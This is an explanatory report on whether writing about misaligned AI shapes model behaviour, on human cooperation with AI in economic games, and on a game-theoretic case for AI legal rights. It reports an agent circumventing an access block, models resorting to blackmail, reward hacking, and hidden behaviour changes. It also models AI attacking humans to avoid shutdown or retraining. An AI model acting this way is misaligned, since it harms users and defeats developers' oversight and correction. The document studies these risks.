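To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 multiple-choice questions with the help of Claude. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so choosing at random would score 50%. The researchers put every question in eight formats, four of which reversed the order of the answers, because small models often favour whichever option comes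 first.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model applies what it learned to new situations.

The researchers also trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only during a short extra stage at the end. The last column of the table gives scores after post-training, with a prompt that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

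| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
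| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering is the best estimate of how much real public writing about AI affected these models. But the filter removed cheerful and neutral text as well as frightening text, so it's unclear how much of the 14-point fall came from removing warnings and stories about evil machines.

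### The good text did more than the bad text

When the researchers spread the documents throughout training, the positive ones lowered the misalignment score by 36 points, while the negative ones raised it by only six. The score started at 45%, so it could have risen much further. On the textbook questions, the negative documents made no difference. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains so much about misbehaving AI that another 1% adds little.

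The gap was much smaller when the documents came at the end of training, where negative documents raised the score by 29 points and positive ones lowered it by 44. A developer who put many stories about treacherous AI into the last stage of training could therefore do real harm. Ordinary warnings on the internet are more like the documents spread throughout training, which did the least harm.

Even the six-point rise is uncertain. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, because each model cost about $35,000. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, and the paper's margins of error cover only differences between question formats.

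Post-training reduced the benefit of the positive documents but didn't remove it. After all the models had the same post-training, the ordinary model scored 34% and the one trained with positive documents throughout scored 9%.

Surprisingly, the model that had seen negative documents throughout scored 21% after post-training, which was lower, and therefore better, than the ordinary model's score. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Negative documents added late still did harm, raising scores to eight or nine points above the ordinary model's.

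Training on the positive documents modestly reduced ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were spread throughout training, and to 47% when they came late in training. Some scores fell more than others. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were spread throughout.

The models may also have learned something narrower than good behaviour. In the comments on an earlier forum version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The score also fell on the textbook questions, which counts against this, although those questions had the same two-choice format and covered related dangers. The fiction results support the reader's guess. Adding stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry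 Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about the kinds of situation in the test.

### The AI Futures Project's objection

The AI Futures Project had dismissed most of this worry before Tice and colleagues published their results. It had a personal interest in the question, since critics had told the group that its scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, might encourage real systems to do the same. (Tice and colleagues later used *AI 2027* as a source for some of their test questions.)

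AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. Claude was trained on many stories about murderous robots, but it mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. Its faults, such as flattering users, usually come from what post-training rewarded.

The group expects post-training to matter even more in future, as companies have models practise on huge numbers of mathematics and coding problems. This training rewards success, so a model might learn to treat rules as obstacles without having seen a story about a rogue AI. The group cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file against instructions. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change themselves.

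The group also pointed out that in Hu and colleagues' experiment, every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced reward hacking.

The results of Tice and colleagues count against the strongest version of this argument, because the ordinary model and the one trained with positive documents still differed by 25 points after identical post-training. But that post-training didn't reward the models for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems, and the AI Futures Project expects this kind of training to dominate. The safety examples also dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Examples that matched the test might have closed the gap.

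The group also wrote that if stories about bad AI can make models worse, stories about good AI should make them better, which would be welcome news. The experiment supports this, since Tice and colleagues found a much larger effect in the good direction, though it came more from documents about specific dilemmas than from stories.

### Tests on larger models

Three groups of researchers have since tried similar methods on larger models, with mixed results.

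OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

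On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. In chat tests, the versions with positive and negative documents usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. The positive documents reduced blackmail more, but the negative ones led to better answers in a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average. This is close to what the AI Futures Project would have predicted.

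Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when a model had to act on its own, it fell back on expectations from pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to the Claude character.

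The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to discourage blackmail. In further tests, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers.

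Differences in post-training may explain why Anthropic's improvements lasted and OpenAI's mostly didn't. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions, so it didn't specifically reinforce what the model had learned about good behaviour.

Anthropic's result doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, as aspirin does with a headache. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction was the most likely source of the model's expectations, but they did not retrain the model without it. Tice and colleagues did something similar with their filter, though only on small models and with a different test.

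Anthropic's researchers also got a large improvement from post-training alone, by training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. Across three tests, including one for blackmail, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1%. The conversations totalled only 3 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the synthetic text that Tice and colleagues spread through training.

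*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe test so far, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a dispatcher's job in which the model chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In later cases where the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

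The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Advocates of hopeful training text may be discouraged that a few examples can override good documents, but the reverse experiment suggests that a few good examples may be able to override bad documents too. A model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

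These results suggest that documents about AI matter most where post-training doesn't determine how a model behaves. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models had identical fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) but adopted different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. A study summarised by the University of Oxford found that training on text about constitutional principles made models less likely to blackmail people, but some of its other benefits faded when the models faced pressure or conflicting values.

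### How much does one author's writing weigh?

An author who worries about corrupting future models can estimate how much their own writing would contribute. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI throughout training, equivalent to 41,000 books of 100,000 words each at roughly three words per four tokens. This raised the model's misalignment score by six points before post-training, but after post-training the model behaved better than the ordinary model. A single book of that length would have made up about one part in four million of the training text.

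Hu and colleagues needed less text because they used it in a concentrated form. Their documents came to about 150 million tokens, or 1,100 such books. Most of the effect had appeared by about 440 books, which is still more than almost anyone will write about any subject.

The AI Futures Project calls its own writing a drop in the ocean, and the same seems true of a typical essay or novel. This defence is weaker for all writing about AI taken together, because the filtering result suggests that existing text about AI does have some effect. But writers could reduce this effect only if nearly all of them cooperated, and even then the older books and films would remain.

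A small amount of text may matter much more when it describes a particular model, because a new model can more easily identify with text about its immediate predecessor than with a novel about an imaginary robot. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the company had published the transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. Version 3 called itself "MechaHitler", people wrote about this online, and version 4 then used the name too.

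### Who can fix the problem most cheaply?

Even complete silence about the dangers of AI might not prevent misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a sufficiently capable system could work out why resources and staying switched on are useful. If so, silence would leave the main danger in place and make it harder for people to prepare. They also blame the developer for any system that becomes dangerous because people criticise it.

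Developers can remove harmful text from the training data, add good examples, or label stories about AI as good or bad and train the model to avoid the bad patterns. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the final stage of training on positive documents added only about 0.2% to the amount of training text. At their prices, the computing time would have cost less than $100 per model, not counting the cost of producing the documents. A leading company would pay far more for a much larger model, but its own staff could make the change. Discouraging people from writing about dangerous AI would be harder, because no campaign could persuade every journalist, novelist and researcher to avoid the subject.

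Removing text also has drawbacks. A model that knows little about misalignment would be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it and to politicians who ask it for advice. Members of Tice's team gave this as a reason not to recommend filtering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that filtering out harmful content consistently made models less safe, though that result concerned harmful text in general, not discussion of AI. Adding good examples avoids these problems and worked better than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

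The case for secrecy is stronger for specific methods. *Consider keeping your threat models private* supports discussing most dangers openly, but recommends keeping them private if they are new, hard to discover or especially horrific. In Transformer's article, Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related point about the security measures developers use to catch misbehaving models. If the training text doesn't describe these measures, a misaligned model has to work out how to evade them and is more likely to make a mistake. This argument depends on what information a model has rather than how it expects an AI to behave, so it would hold even if self-fulfilling misalignment turned out to be unimportant.

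On present evidence, novelists and campaigners have little reason to stay silent for the sake of future models. A warning's effect on human readers is a much better reason to word it carefully. Researchers who publish thousands of transcripts in which a named model lies to its developers should take more care, and could start by telling AI companies which files to leave out of training.

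## Do people cooperate with machines? Evidence from games

What people tell pollsters about AI may not match how they treat it, so researchers have them play games for money with a partner they know to be a machine. People often cooperate less with such a partner than with a human one, a drop researchers call the machine penalty.

If people and advanced AI systems are to coexist, each will sometimes have to pass up a gain for the other's sake. These games test whether people would do so, whereas safety researchers mostly study whether AI systems would.

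### Two games and what counts as exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points each receives.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 70 each | 0 for you, 100 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 100 for you, 0 for your partner | 30 each |

Defecting earns a player 30 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they would get if both cooperated.

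In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player then either shares, which gives both players 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. If *q* is the chance that the second player shares, trusting earns the first player 70*q* points on average. That is better than a safe 30 only when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

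A player exploits a partner by defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection alone doesn't establish exploitation, because a player who expects the partner to defect also does better by defecting. Researchers therefore ask players to predict their partner's choice. In the trust game, the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 points is always exploitation.

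### People expected cooperation and didn't return it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines than with humans. People might defect to protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish, or they might defect to take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

About 1,000 people in the United States each played one game, with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to care about the results of its decisions much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

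They also used chicken and the stag hunt. Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that two defectors get nothing and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 20 points. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
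|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human partners, so mistrust can't explain these results. The gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was largest among second players in the trust game, who could take the extra 30 points without any risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap remained among participants who expected their partner to cooperate: 71% of them cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

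The stag hunt tested whether people like to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but gives up 50 points. Few people did this, and the six-point difference between human and AI partners could be due to chance. Participants mostly trusted the machine in the stag hunt, which has the same basic structure as the earlier game of attack and restraint, since both sides do best if they trust each other.

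An AI that moved first in the trust game and trusted these Americans would earn an average of about 24 points (34% of 70), less than the 30 it could get by ending the game. A human who trusted them would earn about 53. An AI system that learned from such games how to earn points would therefore learn not to trust people. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if no driver lets self-driving cars join a road, those cars will cause their own jams at the side.

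### Japan and the United States

People in Japan treated machines and humans more alike than Americans did. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played those games in the earlier study. They translated the instructions and paid participants similar amounts.

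| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

An AI that trusted these Japanese players would earn about 39 points on average, so trusting them would pay.

Guilt may be part of the reason. After the game, players rated how guilty they felt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI, and felt about equally guilty after exploiting a human.

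These ratings don't prove that guilt prevents exploitation, because they come only from people who exploited their partner and leave out anyone who held back to avoid feeling guilty. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people in Japan may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's points.

Japan may still have a machine penalty. When the researchers combined the second players in the trust game with the people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% of the Japanese cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game. The data for both countries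 date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

### When ChatGPT decides for another person

In those experiments, nobody received the AI's points. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) made the games more realistic by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of a person, who received the money. The main experiment had 2,905 participants, who roughly matched the British population in age, gender and education.

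Participants played five games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a version of the trust game, a coordination game and the ultimatum game. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they name the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a second player a share of 10 units of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses.

| Choice | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
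|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer (ultimatum game) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), the rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 57% with humans and 49% with AI, and this drop lowered the average payoff by 3.2%. The payoff calculation compares pairs of people who both act as they would towards an AI with pairs who both act as they would towards a human, so it leaves out ChatGPT's own choices.

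ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so average payoffs rose when it was involved, according to the published version. But only the people playing against it gained. In this study's version of the game, two cooperators get 5 units each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 1. Two people who play each other at the human cooperation rate of 56% earn about 4.4 each on average. If people cooperate with ChatGPT 49% of the time, they earn about 6.5 on average, while the people it represents earn about 3.0, roughly what they would get if both sides defected.

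Exploitation doesn't explain all five results. Players can't exploit each other in the coordination game, yet they were less likely to name the obvious planet when ChatGPT was choosing for their partner. Participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans. Mistrust therefore seems to have mattered here, unlike in the 2021 study. Participants in that study had heard that the AI was being developed to resemble people.

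When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to hand decisions to the AI. Hiding a machine's identity would therefore increase cooperation, but it would be a poor basis for trust between people and AI, because the benefit might end once people found out.

### Similar cooperation, different motives

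People can cooperate almost equally often with two partners but defect against them for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people in Britain played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round was with a new partner labelled as a human or a bot, and most partners also had a gender label. A computer made every partner's choice at random.

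Participants cooperated with 52% of the supposed humans and 49% of the bots, a difference that could be due to chance. But 40.6% of defections against bots were exploitation, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans. Across all choices, people exploited bots about 21% of the time and humans about 14%. They were slightly less likely to defect out of mistrust with bots, which is why the overall cooperation rates were so close.

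Bazazi and colleagues infer that giving an AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, because earlier studies without gender labels found larger gaps between cooperation with humans and with AI. Their own figures give little support for this. The gap was almost absent for partners who did "not identify with a gender" (48.5% cooperation with bots, 49.0% with humans) and larger for partners labelled female (55.0% with bots, 62.2% with humans). Something else may have narrowed the gap relative to earlier studies. For instance, every participant met both kinds of partner within minutes and may have tried to be consistent.

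### Repeated play and conversation

Most real relationships last longer than one decision, which gives people a selfish reason to cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemma games, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

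Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If you defect from the start, you can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the next four, or 105 in total, so exploiting a partner who retaliates this way earns you less than cooperating.

With that incentive but no conversation, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in only 49% of rounds. When they could chat with it once before each game, the figure rose to 84%. Chatting before every round raised it slightly more, to 85%.

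Another group chatted with a human before every round. Participants in the matching AI group cooperated about eight percentage points more than this group, though by the last three games the gap was no longer distinguishable from chance. So there was no machine penalty when people could talk. But Anwar and Georgalos didn't run a group in which humans played each other without talking, so the study can't show whether talking removed a penalty or there was never one. The AI group also had 120 seconds for each chat and the human group 40, partly to allow for the time GPT-5.2 took to reply.

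The conversations seem to have worked mainly by helping players settle on a plan. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, so a person who believed what it said was rarely disappointed. In chats with the AI, players kept 94 to 98% of promises to cooperate, but carried out threats of punishment only about half the time.

People defected first in nearly all of the breakdowns in cooperation without chat, and in 82 to 95% of those with chat. GPT-5.2 was less forgiving than its human partners. Without chat, it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in most cases kept defecting until the end of the game.

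### Machines in groups

The machine penalty may also disappear when a machine is one member of a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied groups of three people and one bot. They told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was a human. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all four members contributed everything, each would end the round with 150 tokens, but a person got back only 0.375 of a token for each token they contributed.

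The 236 participants in the final sample contributed almost the same amount under both labels, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than five tokens. The amounts that a person and the rest of the group had given in the previous round did predict that person's contribution. Afterwards, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their group, and the label made no detectable difference there either.

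Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had given. They also couldn't exploit only the bot, because holding back tokens would take money from two other people too. The result shows that people can still cooperate with each other when a machine is in the group, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a machine they could single out.

People again cooperate less when they think that all their partners are machines. Mutzner and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which letting players punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but not to the human level. Cooperation reached that level when players could use both rewards and punishments.

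In their October 2026 review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner call the machine penalty a recurrent finding but conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The effect depends on the partner's behaviour, the incentives and the setting. They also distinguish between responding to what a partner does and feeling obliged to return a favour. People may respond to what a machine does without feeling that obligation. They do not estimate an average penalty. Two of the three also worked on the group experiment.

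The experiments fit that distinction fairly well. The penalty was largest when people could take money from a machine without risk to themselves or loss to another human. It was small or absent when the machine could retaliate after a conversation, or when selfishness would also hurt other people. The main exceptions are the results with ChatGPT, where the penalty persisted even though a human stood to lose, and appeared even when people had nothing to gain from defecting.

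### Do attitudes toward AI predict how people play?

General attitudes toward AI are poor predictors of behaviour in these games. Bazazi and colleagues combined participants' answers about AI into one score, from negative to positive. This score had only a weak effect on cooperation, and the effect disappeared once they took gender into account. Dvorak and colleagues found that having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce the penalty.

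More specific beliefs predicted behavior better. In the ChatGPT experiment, the penalty was smaller among people who considered AI trustworthy and those who cared about equal outcomes when dealing with it. In the groups with a supposed AI member, people who trusted the AI contributed more, but those with a more accepting view of AI overall contributed less. That last result comes from about 120 people and a questionnaire they answered after playing, so it may not hold up. Still, it is a reason not to assume that enthusiasm for AI makes people treat it well.

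National attitudes toward machines are also a poor guide to how people treat them. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in Western countries do, yet the Japanese players exploited machines less. People in China had the most positive feelings about AI in Gallup's 37-country study, but Karpus and colleagues also cite research in which people there considered it more acceptable to mistreat a self-driving car than a car with a human driver.

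The link may be weak partly because surveys about AI mostly cover what it will do to people, while these games test what people think they owe a machine. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may still think it's wrong to cheat a machine, and an enthusiast may see AI as a wonderful tool that nobody owes anything.

The Americans in the 2021 study expected the AI to cooperate and took advantage of that, so the machine penalty is different from seeing AI as an enemy. Persuading people that AI is friendly might not reduce this exploitation, and could even encourage it by making machines seem safe to exploit. Frightening people might add mistrust, which would matter most in games like the stag hunt, where cooperation depends on what each side expects the other to do.

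None of these experiments tested that directly, because none gave participants a hopeful or frightening account of AI before they played. A researcher could randomly assign people to read either a warning about AI or a neutral text, then have them play both the trust game and the stag hunt. If fear mainly causes mistrust, the warning should reduce cooperation with machines more in the stag hunt than among second players in the trust game, who have nothing left to fear from their partner.

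### Small stakes and weak partners

The stakes in these games were tiny. In the 2021 study, a point was worth two cents, so a second player who shared with the AI gave up 60 cents. People may be more generous when it costs them little, but it is unclear whether larger sums would widen the gap in how they treat humans and machines or make them equally selfish towards both.

Most of the exploited machines may also have lost nothing. The AI agent in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues had no use for points, and no human received them. A participant who took 100 points could reasonably think she had hurt nobody. Karpus and colleagues mention research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings would go to a person. If people came to believe that an AI system had interests of its own, they might treat it better, but these games can't show whether they would.

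The machines were also much weaker than the systems that worry safety researchers. The AI agents in the early experiments only reproduced human rates of cooperation, and Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. GPT-5.2 could hold a conversation and retaliate, but only within the rules of the game. It could not refuse to play, look for a better partner, hide its intentions for months or take the money by other means.

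A more capable system might be harder to exploit, which would give people a selfish reason to cooperate with it. But people would also have better reasons to fear it. In the trust game, a person who trusts a machine can lose at most 30 points. With a powerful AI system, the worst outcome could be a catastrophe, and even someone who feels guilty about cheating machines might refuse to take that risk. The players also decided for themselves whether to keep their side of a deal, whereas people who make a legal agreement with an AI system would have to rely on later governments, which could cancel it.

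## Could humans and AI systems strike a bargain that voters would keep?

People and a powerful AI system could both lose by fighting, even if they want very different things. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why they might fight anyway, using a theory political scientists developed to explain wars between countries.

In the bargaining model of war, two sides want the same resources. They can agree on how to divide them or fight for all of them, but fighting destroys some. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. The winner would get the remaining 80%, so each side would get 40% on average from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war.

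Wars still happen, partly because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side in the example put its own chance of winning at 70%, each would expect to get 56% of the pot by fighting. Together they would demand 112%, so no split could satisfy both.

Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be especially likely between humans and AI. A score on a multiple-choice test reveals little about who would win a war, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. Either side might bluff, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they can't lose.

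Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both but one side can't trust the other to keep it. AI systems keep getting more capable, so they may soon be able to demand better terms. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% next year, and a war would destroy 20% of whatever remained to be divided.

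- **War this year** earns humans 144 on average, which is 90% of 160.
- **Peace** earns them at most 136. They could get the whole 100 this year, but next year the AI could expect 64 from fighting, so it would leave them no more than 36.

Humans therefore do better by attacking now. If the AI could make a binding promise to leave humans 50 next year, they would get 150 in total, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 16 it can expect from war this year. But by next year the AI would have no reason to settle for 50. Goldstein's historical examples of attacks on a rising power include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

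Some bargains would change the balance of power. An AI that won the right to improve itself could use its new abilities to renegotiate the deal, and if it accepted an off switch, humans could use that to renegotiate too. A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities to protect their own, but AI systems may have no cities to protect.

### Why both sides would attack by default

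Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and trade between people and AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops the idea of trade into a legal proposal to give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The purpose is to protect humans, so the case for these rights doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

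The proposal is meant for misaligned systems of roughly human ability. People could control much weaker systems without a bargain, and much stronger systems might not need one.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and because the police and the government would support the company, it has a reason to treat them as enemies too. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a game, with the AI's payoff given first:

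| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Unlike in the earlier game of restraint and attack, trust alone can't bring peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help either, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

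### Why a right not to be switched off would not be enough

The simplest concession would be a law against deleting AI systems. Companies could still make a system work almost entirely for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose an AI that obeyed under these conditions would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. Obeying would then be better for the AI than the 1,000 it gets when both sides attack.

This peace would depend on continued exploitation. If people became kinder and left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The peace would also depend on the exact payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both sides.

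Salib and Goldstein also object that humans would have little reason to keep the promise. Whatever the AI gains from such a right, humans lose, so a more generous right is more tempting to cancel. Humans would be even more tempted if they expected the AI to become stronger. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and humans who realise that have a reason to attack even sooner.

### How trade is meant to make peace pay

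A contract in which humans and AI promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker could destroy the courts that enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain, so humans would have a selfish reason to let the arrangement continue.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking.

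Contracts would do an AI little good if its owner could confiscate what it earned, so it also needs property rights. Salib and Goldstein compare such confiscation with the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. An AI also needs the right to sue for deliberate harm under tort law, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

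The package leaves out rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, because AI systems could use them to gain power quickly or in secret. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on voting rights, since foreigners can make contracts in countries where they can't vote. Goldstein goes further in the paper on war and suggests that AI systems could become citizens or have a democratic state of their own.

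Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is some evidence that trade can make voters more peaceful by giving them a financial stake in peace. But neither side in that conflict was likely to become vastly more capable than the other within a few years.

### How long the bargain would have to last

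The figure of 1,667 trades is correct only if the arrangement doesn't end early and future gains count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally mean that more trades were needed. But more trades can make up for discounting only if the discount is small, and the same is true of the risk that the arrangement ends early. If that risk were 0.1% after each trade, each side could expect to gain only 3,000 in total from trading, and would gain more by attacking. The risk has to be below 0.06% per trade for trading to be the better choice.

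The political implications depend on how fast the two sides trade. The table uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs and assumes both sides keep what they have earned if a government cancels the arrangement.

| Trades per year | Time needed to earn 5,000 | Highest yearly risk of cancellation at which trade still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 years | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 months | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2 months | over 99% |

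The payoffs are invented, so these percentages are not forecasts. But a bargain that delivers its benefits within months could hold despite unreliable politics, while one that takes decades would need support from many successive governments. The limits would be stricter if a hostile government also confiscated the AI's earnings.

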